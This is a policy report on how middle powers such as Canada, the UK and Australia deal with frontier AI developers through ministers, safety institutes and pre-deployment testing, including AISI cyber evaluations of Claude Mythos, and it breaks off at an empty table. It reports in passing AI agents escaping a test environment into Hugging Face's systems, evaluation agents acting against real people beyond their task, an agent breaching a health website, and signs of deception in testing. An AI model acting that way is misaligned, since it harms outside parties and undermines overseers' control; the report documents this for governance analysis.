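# How middle powers deal with frontier AI developers on safety and security

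## Middle powers and the foreign companies that build frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a handful of companies build them. The best known of these frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all American-owned. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba build the closest rivals to their models. People in almost every other country use these models or are affected by others' use of them, but their governments have little say over how the companies train or release the models. Writers on AI policy call the more influential of these countries "middle powers". Here the term means a state with real economic and diplomatic weight that does not host the leading frontier developers and cannot set terms for them alone.

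Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not "ultimately be forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*, the Forum's transcript). A hegemon is a state strong enough to dominate others, and hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. Only one sentence of the speech was about AI, in a passage that also covered Ukraine, the Arctic and critical minerals. Carney's general argument was that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon negotiates from weakness and accepts what it is offered.

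### Which states count

Scholars of international relations have not agreed on a definition of "middle power", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), and writers on AI have narrowed the term in different ways. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* uses it for most advanced economies other than the United States and China. A Chatham House paper on AI sovereignty uses it for countries that cannot compete with those two but still aim to influence how AI develops and how states govern it. Schwab and colleagues use it for countries that host no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of models, but have some leverage over how companies deploy them through their markets, regional influence or rule-making. This definition does not require a country to be rich. It includes Kenya and Nigeria,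 which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions studied.

Schwab and colleagues use a 2025 Californian statute's definition of a frontier model, one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to decide which countries host a frontier developer. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but are estimated to fall below this threshold.

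Some writers reject the label "middle power". Two days after the Davos speech, Kirton (2026), in *Carney's Canada Is a Principal Power in a G7-Centred World*, argued that Canada ranks higher than its prime minister had suggested. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* prefers "AI bridge powers" and claims that these countries could pool their computing power and build competitive frontier models together. The cost makes that doubtful. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to that.

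The United Kingdom is the hardest country to classify as a middle power. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, and *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls it the only leading Western frontier lab outside the United States. The UK also has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says the institute gives the country a standing "that capital cannot buy". On 16 April 2026, technology secretary Liz Kendall counted Britain among the top three countries for AI in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall 2026). On 28 April, in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, she grouped it with the middle powers, promising closer work with "other so-called middle power nations", and Reuters reported that her examples were France,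 Germany and Canada.

The UK is still a middle power. DeepMind is part of Google, an American company, and most of the computing power behind frontier models is in the United States. When Anthropic withdrew its best models worldwide in June 2026, British users lost access too. Unlike Canada and Australia, the UK has a frontier lab's head office within reach of its law, but this gives the British government no control over Anthropic or OpenAI.

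The main cases here are Canada, the UK, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. All six are in the sample of Schwab and colleagues, and all are outside the European Union, whose AI Act is the only law in that sample that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The six have to rely on their own ministries, agencies and supervisors. Their positions differ a good deal. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, separates countries deep inside the AI supply chain from those mainly exposed to AI's effects. South Korea is plainly in the first group. It makes memory chips that American companies need, and its science ministry counted eight notable Korean AI models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese. Australia is closer to the second group, though the Lowy Institute sees its critical minerals and specialised datasets as a source of some influence.

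### Where the dependence comes from

A developer knows more about its model than anyone outside the company. Training determines most of what a model can do, and every product that runs on the model inherits those abilities. Schwab and colleagues point out that one model serves so many purposes that nobody can see them all from a single application. A health ministry that buys a chatbot to book appointments learns how well it books them, but not whether the underlying model could also break into a hospital's network. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that insight into the strengths and weaknesses of models is found primarily in the frontier labs. Outsiders can narrow the gap by testing a model, but only if the developer lets them use it or publishes it for anyone to download.

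A developer's home government can order it to restrict foreign access to its models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone until the US government relented. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity* that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances. A contract usually does not protect the customer, because the law obliges the developer to stop providing access. China could restrict its own companies' future models in the same way.

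Finding another supplier is hard because two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. By Kendall's figures, five companies hold 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

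Harm from a frontier model can fall on countries that had no part in building it or deciding who could use it. Software attacks crossed borders well before frontier AI. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a self-spreading program that infected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide in 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England. AI makes the skilled labour for such attacks cheaper. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction, did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though it also invented some results that the operators had to check by hand.

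Attackers can use AI without an account with an American company. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026, so anyone with enough computing power can run it independently of the developer. When British and American government testers tried it on a simulated corporate network, it completed the whole 32-step intrusion in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in six or seven. AI can also cause harm without an attacker. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested with reduced safeguards had left what the company believed was an isolated environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

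### Claude Mythos in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that, by the company's account, could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic held the model back from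 general release and gave it to selected organisations, mostly American among those it named, so that they could repair their software first. Governments elsewhere depend on much of the same software, but apart from the UK, whose institute tested the model, few could check the claims or scan their own systems with it. Anthropic also warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. Chatham House described the resulting fear that most governments and central banks would come to depend on American firms for their cyber security.

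### What a government can seek

A middle power can seek information about a foreign developer's model, access to it, a change in the developer's conduct, or protection from what the model can do. These goals call for different instruments, some of which need more cooperation from abroad than others.

| Aim | Main instruments | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Testing by a national AI institute, memoranda of understanding, hearings, incident reports | The developer's, unless a law compels disclosure |
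| Access | Places in a developer's restricted programme, guarantees between governments | The developer's and its home government's |
| Change in conduct | Binding law, bargaining, joint pressure with other states | The developer's, under legal or commercial pressure |
| Protection | Cyber security rules, bank supervision, emergency planning | Mostly domestic bodies' |

At a minimum, a government can ask a developer for information. A national AI institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks, can examine a model before the developer releases it, which is called a pre-deployment evaluation. A memorandum of understanding often sets the terms. This is a written statement of intended cooperation that courts will not normally enforce. Ministers and parliaments can also question company executives, and an incident report notifies a government that a developer's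 system has caused or risked harm. However, a government may learn of a danger without being able to stop it. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its own findings.

Governments want access to a model to test it and to repair their own systems before an attacker finds the same flaws. Repair requires much more access. A testing institute can do useful work with one team in a few weeks, whereas banks, hospitals and power companies would need the model for as long as they run software. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models running on domestic computers as a fallback. The guarantees would have to bind the developer's home government as well as the developer, since the American order of June 2026 at first made no exception for allies.

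A change in conduct might mean a delayed release, a stronger safeguard or a duty to test. Binding law is the obvious way to require this, but middle powers have used it sparingly. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and the duties fall far more on organisations that deploy, buy or distribute AI than on those that build it. Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues set out to examine, thinks middle powers should focus on deployment, because a US government that treats AI development as a strategic imperative will not let foreign rules bind it. This argument has merit, but rules on deployment come too late to prevent some harms. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children, an example from Schwab and colleagues, depends on its training data and safety tuning. A country that regulates only its own users can punish the person who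 makes such an image but has no say over the model used to make it. Chatham House suggests that countries negotiating as a bloc could use the companies' desire for trust and stability as leverage.

Protection is the aim a government can pursue most fully on its own authority. It can order departments to fix known flaws faster and set security rules for power and telecommunications companies. Its prudential supervisor, which checks how safely banks and insurers operate, can require them to show that they could keep vital services running through an attack. Ordinary precautions still matter a lot, because the AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Any organisation can also confine the AI agents on its own network without owning a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski worry about speed, because frontier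 models are finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. A defender without a comparable model may have to wait for someone else to find the flaw and issue the repair.

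## Which minister is responsible for AI

In every middle power, the tools for dealing with a frontier AI developer are divided among several ministers. One oversees the security of power stations, another oversees banks, and another is responsible for privacy law. Canada has added a minister for AI. The UK ran AI policy from a technology department until July 2026, when a new prime minister abolished the department. Australia leaves the work to its existing ministers, with a small office to coordinate them, while Japan and South Korea put their heads of government in charge.

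An AI minister can issue binding orders to a company only where a statute allows it. Most of the useful statutes are older than the AI posts and give that power to someone else.

### Canada's AI minister

Carney made Evan Solomon Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation in May 2025. Solomon still held the post on 10 November 2026, when he took questions in Vancouver (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). Carney needed no Act of Parliament to create the post. It came without a separate department, and Solomon's officials work in the Department of Industry. He is also responsible for the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, so helping businesses grow is part of his job (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026).

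Solomon's hour of answering MPs' questions on 5 February 2026 showed the limits of his post. In the transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence, Number 026* (2026), he described updating privacy law as part of his remit but referred MPs to a colleague on many other subjects. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, wanted to split a criminal justice bill so that Parliament could quickly ban the sharing of sexual deepfakes. Solomon shared the aim but said he could not negotiate for the justice minister. When Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked how Canada was preparing for cyber attacks that AI carries out mostly by itself, Solomon pointed to a bill from the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree. The heritage minister was responsible for social media harms, and the provinces decided how much electricity data centres could have.

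Barrett also brought up a chatbot at Canada's tax agency, which he said had cost C$18 million and given wrong information 66 per cent of the time. Solomon would not call this unacceptable. He answered that the Treasury Board (the cabinet committee that oversees government administration) and the procurement department had rigorous rules for buying technology. An AI minister may therefore have to answer for a failed government system that he has no authority to withdraw.

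Solomon has more control over subsidies and the bills he sponsors. He speaks for a C$2 billion programme to give Canadian companies and researchers more computing power. By November he had tabled legislation that would give people the right to have their data deleted and AI deepfakes taken down. It would also stop surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set each customer's price. But he has no general power to make a foreign developer submit a model for testing or delay its release. An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have let a minister order an audit of a high-impact AI system, or stop its use if it threatened serious and imminent harm. That bill lapsed in January 2025 (Baker McKenzie, *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy*, 2026), before Solomon took office.

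A dedicated minister at least gives Parliament an obvious person to question, but MPs had to be persistent to get Solomon to appear. John Brassard, the chair, said the committee had approached Solomon's office 11 times and voted to hear him for two hours, but he gave it only one.

### The UK's technology department and its abolition

Britain created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023, which put AI and science under a secretary of state, a full cabinet member with civil servants and a large budget. In *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Peter Kyle, then secretary of state, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the chancellor had just raised public research spending to more than £20 billion, and DSIT's own research budget by 8.5 per cent in real terms. Canada's AI minister does not have a comparable department.

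DSIT lasted less than three and a half years. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged it into a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Jonathan Reynolds became business secretary with science added to his brief (Jones 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*), and Kendall left the government. Burnham also made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*).

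AI therefore gained a minister who attends cabinet in the same week that it lost its department. Narayan can argue a case directly to the prime minister, which a junior minister can rarely do. But secretaries of state control departmental budgets and sign most of the orders, so he needs their agreement to get much done.

A British prime minister can reorganise departments without passing an Act, so a change like this is quick but unsettling. Three days after the merger became public, Labour announced that Chris McDonald would be science minister while officials insisted that nobody had decided, according to Times Higher Education's *McDonald seen as likely science minister amid reshuffle confusion* (2026). McDonald got the job. His official profile, *Chris McDonald MP* (2025, updated September 2026), lists technology investment, "international tech" and the Office for Investment among his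 responsibilities, but does not list AI. A foreign developer planning a British data centre may therefore need to talk to one minister about the investment and another about its models. Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, warned in its *Changes to government science department* that science must not become a "junior partner" in the merged department. AI safety policy could also suffer if ministers there prioritise trade and investment.

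### Australia's Office of AI

Australia has no cabinet minister whose main job is AI. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, prime minister Anthony Albanese said that AI touched the work of every minister and that the government had so far responded "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". That day he set up the Office of AI in his own department by executive decision, and named no budget for it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *PM&C Organisation Chart* (2026), dated 3 August, shows two senior posts in the office, held by Fergus Hanson as head and Peter Good as assistant secretary.

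Hanson's team works with Tim Ayres, the industry and innovation minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. Its main task is to coordinate the design of national AI standards, which the government wants to put before Parliament in early 2027. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes these standards as covering copyright protection for Australian creators and the energy and water that data centres use. It also lists unlocking "AI training in Australia" among the office's tasks, but does not mention testing frontier models or responding to an AI incident.

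Other ministers kept their responsibilities. On 20 July six of them issued a joint statement, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which names a lead for each reform. Communications minister Anika Wells is responsible for the digital duty of care, a planned law that would make AI companies build in safety and act on potential harms in advance. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland is responsible for privacy and the rules for automated decisions in federal agencies. The employment minister handles workplace safety, and an assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio handles consumer law. The deputy prime minister and the home affairs minister handle national security.

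Funding follows the same pattern. The finance minister announced the plan for the public service's own use of AI. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026) puts the cost at A$225.2 million over four years, spread across several agencies. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which is in Ayres's department, has A$29.9 million over four years, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. The government is spending more than seven times as much on its own use of AI as on the institute that studies AI's dangers.

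This arrangement keeps each problem with officials who know the subject. Rowland's department, for example, understands privacy law better than a new AI ministry would. The arrangement works less well when a problem crosses portfolios or two ministers disagree. Kuang's *Australia is changing course on AI* reports that David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, objected that the office has no statutory powers and amounts to "a single door" in the prime minister's office. Opposition leader Angus Taylor thought it would only add bureaucracy. Shoebridge is right about the law, but he underestimates the importance of the office's location, because a minister who ignores Hanson may have to explain why to Albanese. The office has that authority only while the prime minister takes an interest.

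Parliament has since created its own forum for subjects that cross portfolios, a joint select committee on AI appointed on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator in response to an OpenAI agent's breach of a health department website, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports.

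### Leadership from the centre in Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 established a central body, the AI Strategic Headquarters, in the cabinet. The prime minister heads it and all the other ministers are members, so the prime minister can settle a dispute there between, say, the industry and digital ministers. The government's powers over companies are much weaker. It can investigate misuse of AI and give companies guidance, but the Act does not provide for fines.

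South Korea's president chairs a national committee on AI strategy, while the science ministry administers the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The science minister has also been a deputy prime minister since October 2025, with a role in coordinating other ministries. Unlike Solomon, the South Korean minister has a department, a general AI law to enforce and formal seniority over most colleagues. The law covers both industry development and public trust in AI, so the ministry promotes and regulates the same companies.

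A head of government can overrule a reluctant minister, which neither Solomon nor Hanson can do. But a prime minister has many other concerns, and a council of all ministers is too large to run the response to a fast-moving incident. Officials below the council still have to do the daily work.

### What needs a colleague's signature

The table gives the usual home of five powers that a government would need if a frontier model became dangerous.

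| Power | Canada | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Signals agency under the defence minister; public safety minister for new law | National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Signals agency under the defence minister; home affairs minister for policy |
| Critical infrastructure | Public safety and sector ministers; provinces for most electricity | Sector ministers and their regulators | Home affairs minister, with the states |
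| Financial regulation | Finance minister and OSFI, the prudential supervisor | Treasury, Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | Treasurer and independent regulators |
| Privacy | AI minister for the law on companies; independent commissioner | DSIT until July 2026; independent regulator | Attorney-General; independent commissioner |
| Procurement | Treasury Board and procurement minister | Cabinet Office for the rules; departments for purchases | Finance minister for the rules; departments for purchases |

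Foreign ministers lead diplomacy in all three countries, though AI ministers also do some of it. Solomon said in November that he and Carney had proposed a Technology Stability Board, through which countries would cooperate on testing models and reporting incidents.

Suppose a developer announces a model that can break into the software Canadian hospitals use. Solomon can call the company's executives and ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the model, if the company agrees. He cannot tell the cyber agency to scan hospital networks, because it answers to the defence minister, and hospitals are mainly a provincial responsibility. If banks run the same software, OSFI decides what to ask of them, and even the finance minister does not direct its supervision of a particular bank. Only the Treasury Board or the department that signed a federal contract could suspend it. If the United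 States blocks foreign access to the model, the foreign minister or Carney has to raise it with Washington. Solomon could help most by bringing these people together early, which he can do without statutory power as long as the prime minister supports him.

### Promotion and safety in one portfolio

Solomon, Ayres and South Korea's science minister all have to attract AI investment and protect the public from AI. Critics see a conflict of interest. A minister whose success depends on investment and adoption has a reason to play down dangers or avoid rules that might drive companies away.

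Canada's dealings with Cohere, a Canadian developer, show how one minister can have several roles towards the same company. The government gave Cohere C$240 million towards a data centre and signed a memorandum of understanding to use its technology. Michael Cooper, a Conservative MP, complained to the ethics committee that the money had gone on to CoreWeave, an American company that would build and run the centre. Solomon replied that he was proud of the investment and was "not going to talk down Cohere". That is a normal response from an industry minister, but Solomon is also preparing the privacy law that Cohere will have to obey, and the department that funds Cohere also houses the safety institute that might test its models.

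Foreign developers can exploit the same conflict by offering investment that a middle power may find hard to turn down. According to Kuang, Anthropic lobbied the Australian government for clarity on copyright in exchange for an investment of A$21.6 billion.

Defenders of the combined portfolio reply that investment talks give a minister access to companies that could otherwise ignore a middle power. Executives have more reason to meet a minister who can help with land, electricity or a government contract, and Solomon's meetings with Anthropic took place while he held both roles. Albanese made a similar argument in Sydney. He said Australia can set terms because AI companies need physical sites, but that it can do so only before they have built what they want. He then said no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control. Anthropic said it respected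 the announcement and would take its responsibilities seriously.

The copyright case partly supports this reply. Albanese did not give way in public, even with a very large investment on offer. But his terms concerned data centres and creative work inside Australia. It is much harder to use a building permit to make a developer delay a model or strengthen its safeguards everywhere, because the company can build elsewhere and Australians will still be exposed to the model.

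The Canadian government argues in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that safety and growth support each other. It calls trust the foundation of confident adoption and cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. This argument is persuasive for privacy or faulty chatbots, because customers may avoid a product they distrust. It is less persuasive for hacking, because a hospital can suffer an AI-assisted attack without having adopted AI, and protecting it might require delaying a release, which would cost the developer sales.

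In 1974 the US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and moved regulation to a separate body. Australia's planned regulator and the digital regulator that Solomon described in November could separate these roles for AI. Ministers could still talk to companies about investment, while officials they cannot overrule would do the testing and enforcement. Ayres has defended keeping the Australian institute in his department, telling senators he had no doubt that officials would give him "frank and fearless advice". However, a minister can ignore private advice, and one who is seeking investment from a company has a reason to do so.

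### AI for All as a test

Carney launched AI for All, Canada's national AI strategy, on 4 June 2026. It includes more than C$2 billion in spending, some of which the government had already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). Protecting Canadians is the first of the strategy's six pillars. The others cover skills, adoption, domestic infrastructure, Canadian companies and international partnerships. Before the strategy was published, 160 academics, lawyers and other critics complained that the public consultation prioritized business and economic interests.

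Most of the measurable targets are economic. The government wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent, and wants adoption to create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. The safety commitments include new privacy and online safety laws, a certificate for trustworthy AI products and work on labelling AI-generated content. None of these has a deadline. *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (The Canadian Press, in Darpan, 2026) also calls the whole strategy light on timelines and details.

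The strategy attaches a sum of money to only one action under the protection pillar. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million, less than 2.5 per cent of the strategy's total, to track risks, do research and conduct "transparent evaluations" of models. This roughly doubles the institute's original funding of C$50 million over five years. On frontier models, the government promises to "proactively work with frontier AI companies and international partners", which leaves the companies free to decline.

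Spending is an imperfect measure of how seriously a government takes safety, because a privacy law costs far less than a supercomputer. Solomon's bill was before Parliament by November. Canada also pays for safety work outside the institute. Jäger reports that Canada and Germany have put $150 million into an attempt by Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, to build AI that cannot "go rogue". The combined portfolio would face a harder test if the institute found a serious flaw in a model from Cohere, or from a foreign developer negotiating a data centre in Canada. The minister would then have to decide whether to support publishing a finding that could hurt a company he had been trying to help.

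## National AI safety and security institutes

Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which Bloomberg has described as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, needs a developer's permission to test a closed model. Britain has no law requiring independent evaluation, so the institute relies on the voluntary cooperation of mostly American companies. It has tested more than 30 frontier models on that basis since 2023. The institutes of other middle powers are smaller and mostly newer, and they have had much less access.

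### How an institute tests a foreign model

Testing begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer, often a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all agreed to let the UK institute test models before release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. A developer can decline to sign, or sign and then withhold a particular model from testing, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

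A developer's home government can also delay testing by another country's institute. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had examined them, so that the US could secure its own systems first. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request was not a legal order, but Anthropic appears to have complied. The White House reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days.

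Institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government could therefore still learn roughly what closed models could do half a year earlier, even if every American company denied it access.

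Once an institute and a developer have an agreement, they settle what form of access testers will get. Testers might get the same version as a paying customer, which shows what the public will be able to do with the model, or one with the safeguards switched off, which shows what an attacker could do after defeating them. A developer can refuse either, and can also withhold its training methods. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that there is no agreed definition of "adequate" access. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to request documents and evaluate models, but RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. The UK institute's lack of legal power may be one reason companies cooperate with it.

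The testers then give the model tasks to do, for example in hacking or biology, and try to get past its safeguards. They choose the tasks, but the developer can limit their time with the model and how heavily they use it. These limits matter because models often do better with more computing power to work through a problem. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

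Tests can also harm outsiders. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, and it resumed most testing around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

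Next, the testers tell the developer what they found. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the AI Security Institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. According to CEPA, OpenAI fixed all of them. It could have refused, because the institute cannot order a repair or delay a release. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

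The institute can publish its own results, but they may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. A developer can object to publishing these, and an institute that overrode the objection might not get access to the developer's next model. Developers have already kept some findings from the public. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its safety work (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

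Finally, the institute advises ministers. The developer cannot veto this advice, although it may have limited what the institute could learn. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a letter, which he read from at a parliamentary committee the next day and then published. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, while stressing its uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be more open, but he did not announce any power to make them submit a model.

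### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up the UK's institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time the government hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and that only governments could test for some national security risks because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a company can check whether its model explains how a virus spreads, but it may not know which missing detail has held back a real weapons programme.

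Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reported that the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including crime. RUSI places the change in a wider trend of governments treating AI as a security matter, which leaves decisions to fewer people with less public debate. The institute's programme narrowed less than its name did, and still lists research on how AI might manipulate people, whether models behave as their developers intend, and how society could adapt to widespread AI.

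The institute had £66 million in 2025–26. DSIT then planned £60 million a year until 2029–30, a small cut while models were improving very quickly. The government has since changed that plan. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) put the institute's share of an October 2026 spending package at £120 million. The institute also has priority use of public supercomputers.

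The institute employs more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies and universities. Recruiting them is one of its more surprising achievements, because government salaries are lower than those companies pay. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, credits early political support and freedom to operate as well as money. According to CEPA, the recruits also helped the institute win the trust of the companies they had left. However, testers may hesitate to criticise former colleagues or a future employer. The institute has nevertheless found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

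Some of the institute's supporters think it relies too heavily on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers and to study how to identify and trace AI agents. Neither task would depend on an American company's permission, but ministers would not learn from either one what an unreleased model can do. Providing that information is the main thing the institute does that other British bodies cannot.

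### Testing Claude Mythos

The AI Security Institute published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two types of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

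Each of these challenges tests an isolated skill, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos had ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos was still improving as it approached the token limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

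Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents a site with industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of whether it can attack industrial machinery. A month later, a newer version of Mythos finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

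Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be luck. It is much more certain that Mythos can complete such an attack, because one success is enough to show that.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The test therefore cannot show whether Mythos could stay hidden, or how far it would get before a security team disconnected the machine it was using. The lack of defenders also makes a 30 per cent success rate hard to interpret, because an attacker who can retry freely will probably succeed within a few attempts, while one whose first failure alerts the defenders may get only one. Mythos also started with access to the network and instructions to attack it. The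 institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The institute then built harder simulations with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and the cyber security centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The weak defences of The Last Ones are therefore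 much less reason for reassurance than they were in April.

Such tests go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

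Testers look for more than ability. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount in *Access is Not Safety* that cyber testing of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 showed the institute risks of autonomy and deception more clearly than it had ever seen them in the real world.

### Institutes in Canada, Australia and Asia

| Institute | Opened | Home and public money | Examples of published work |
|---|---|---|---|
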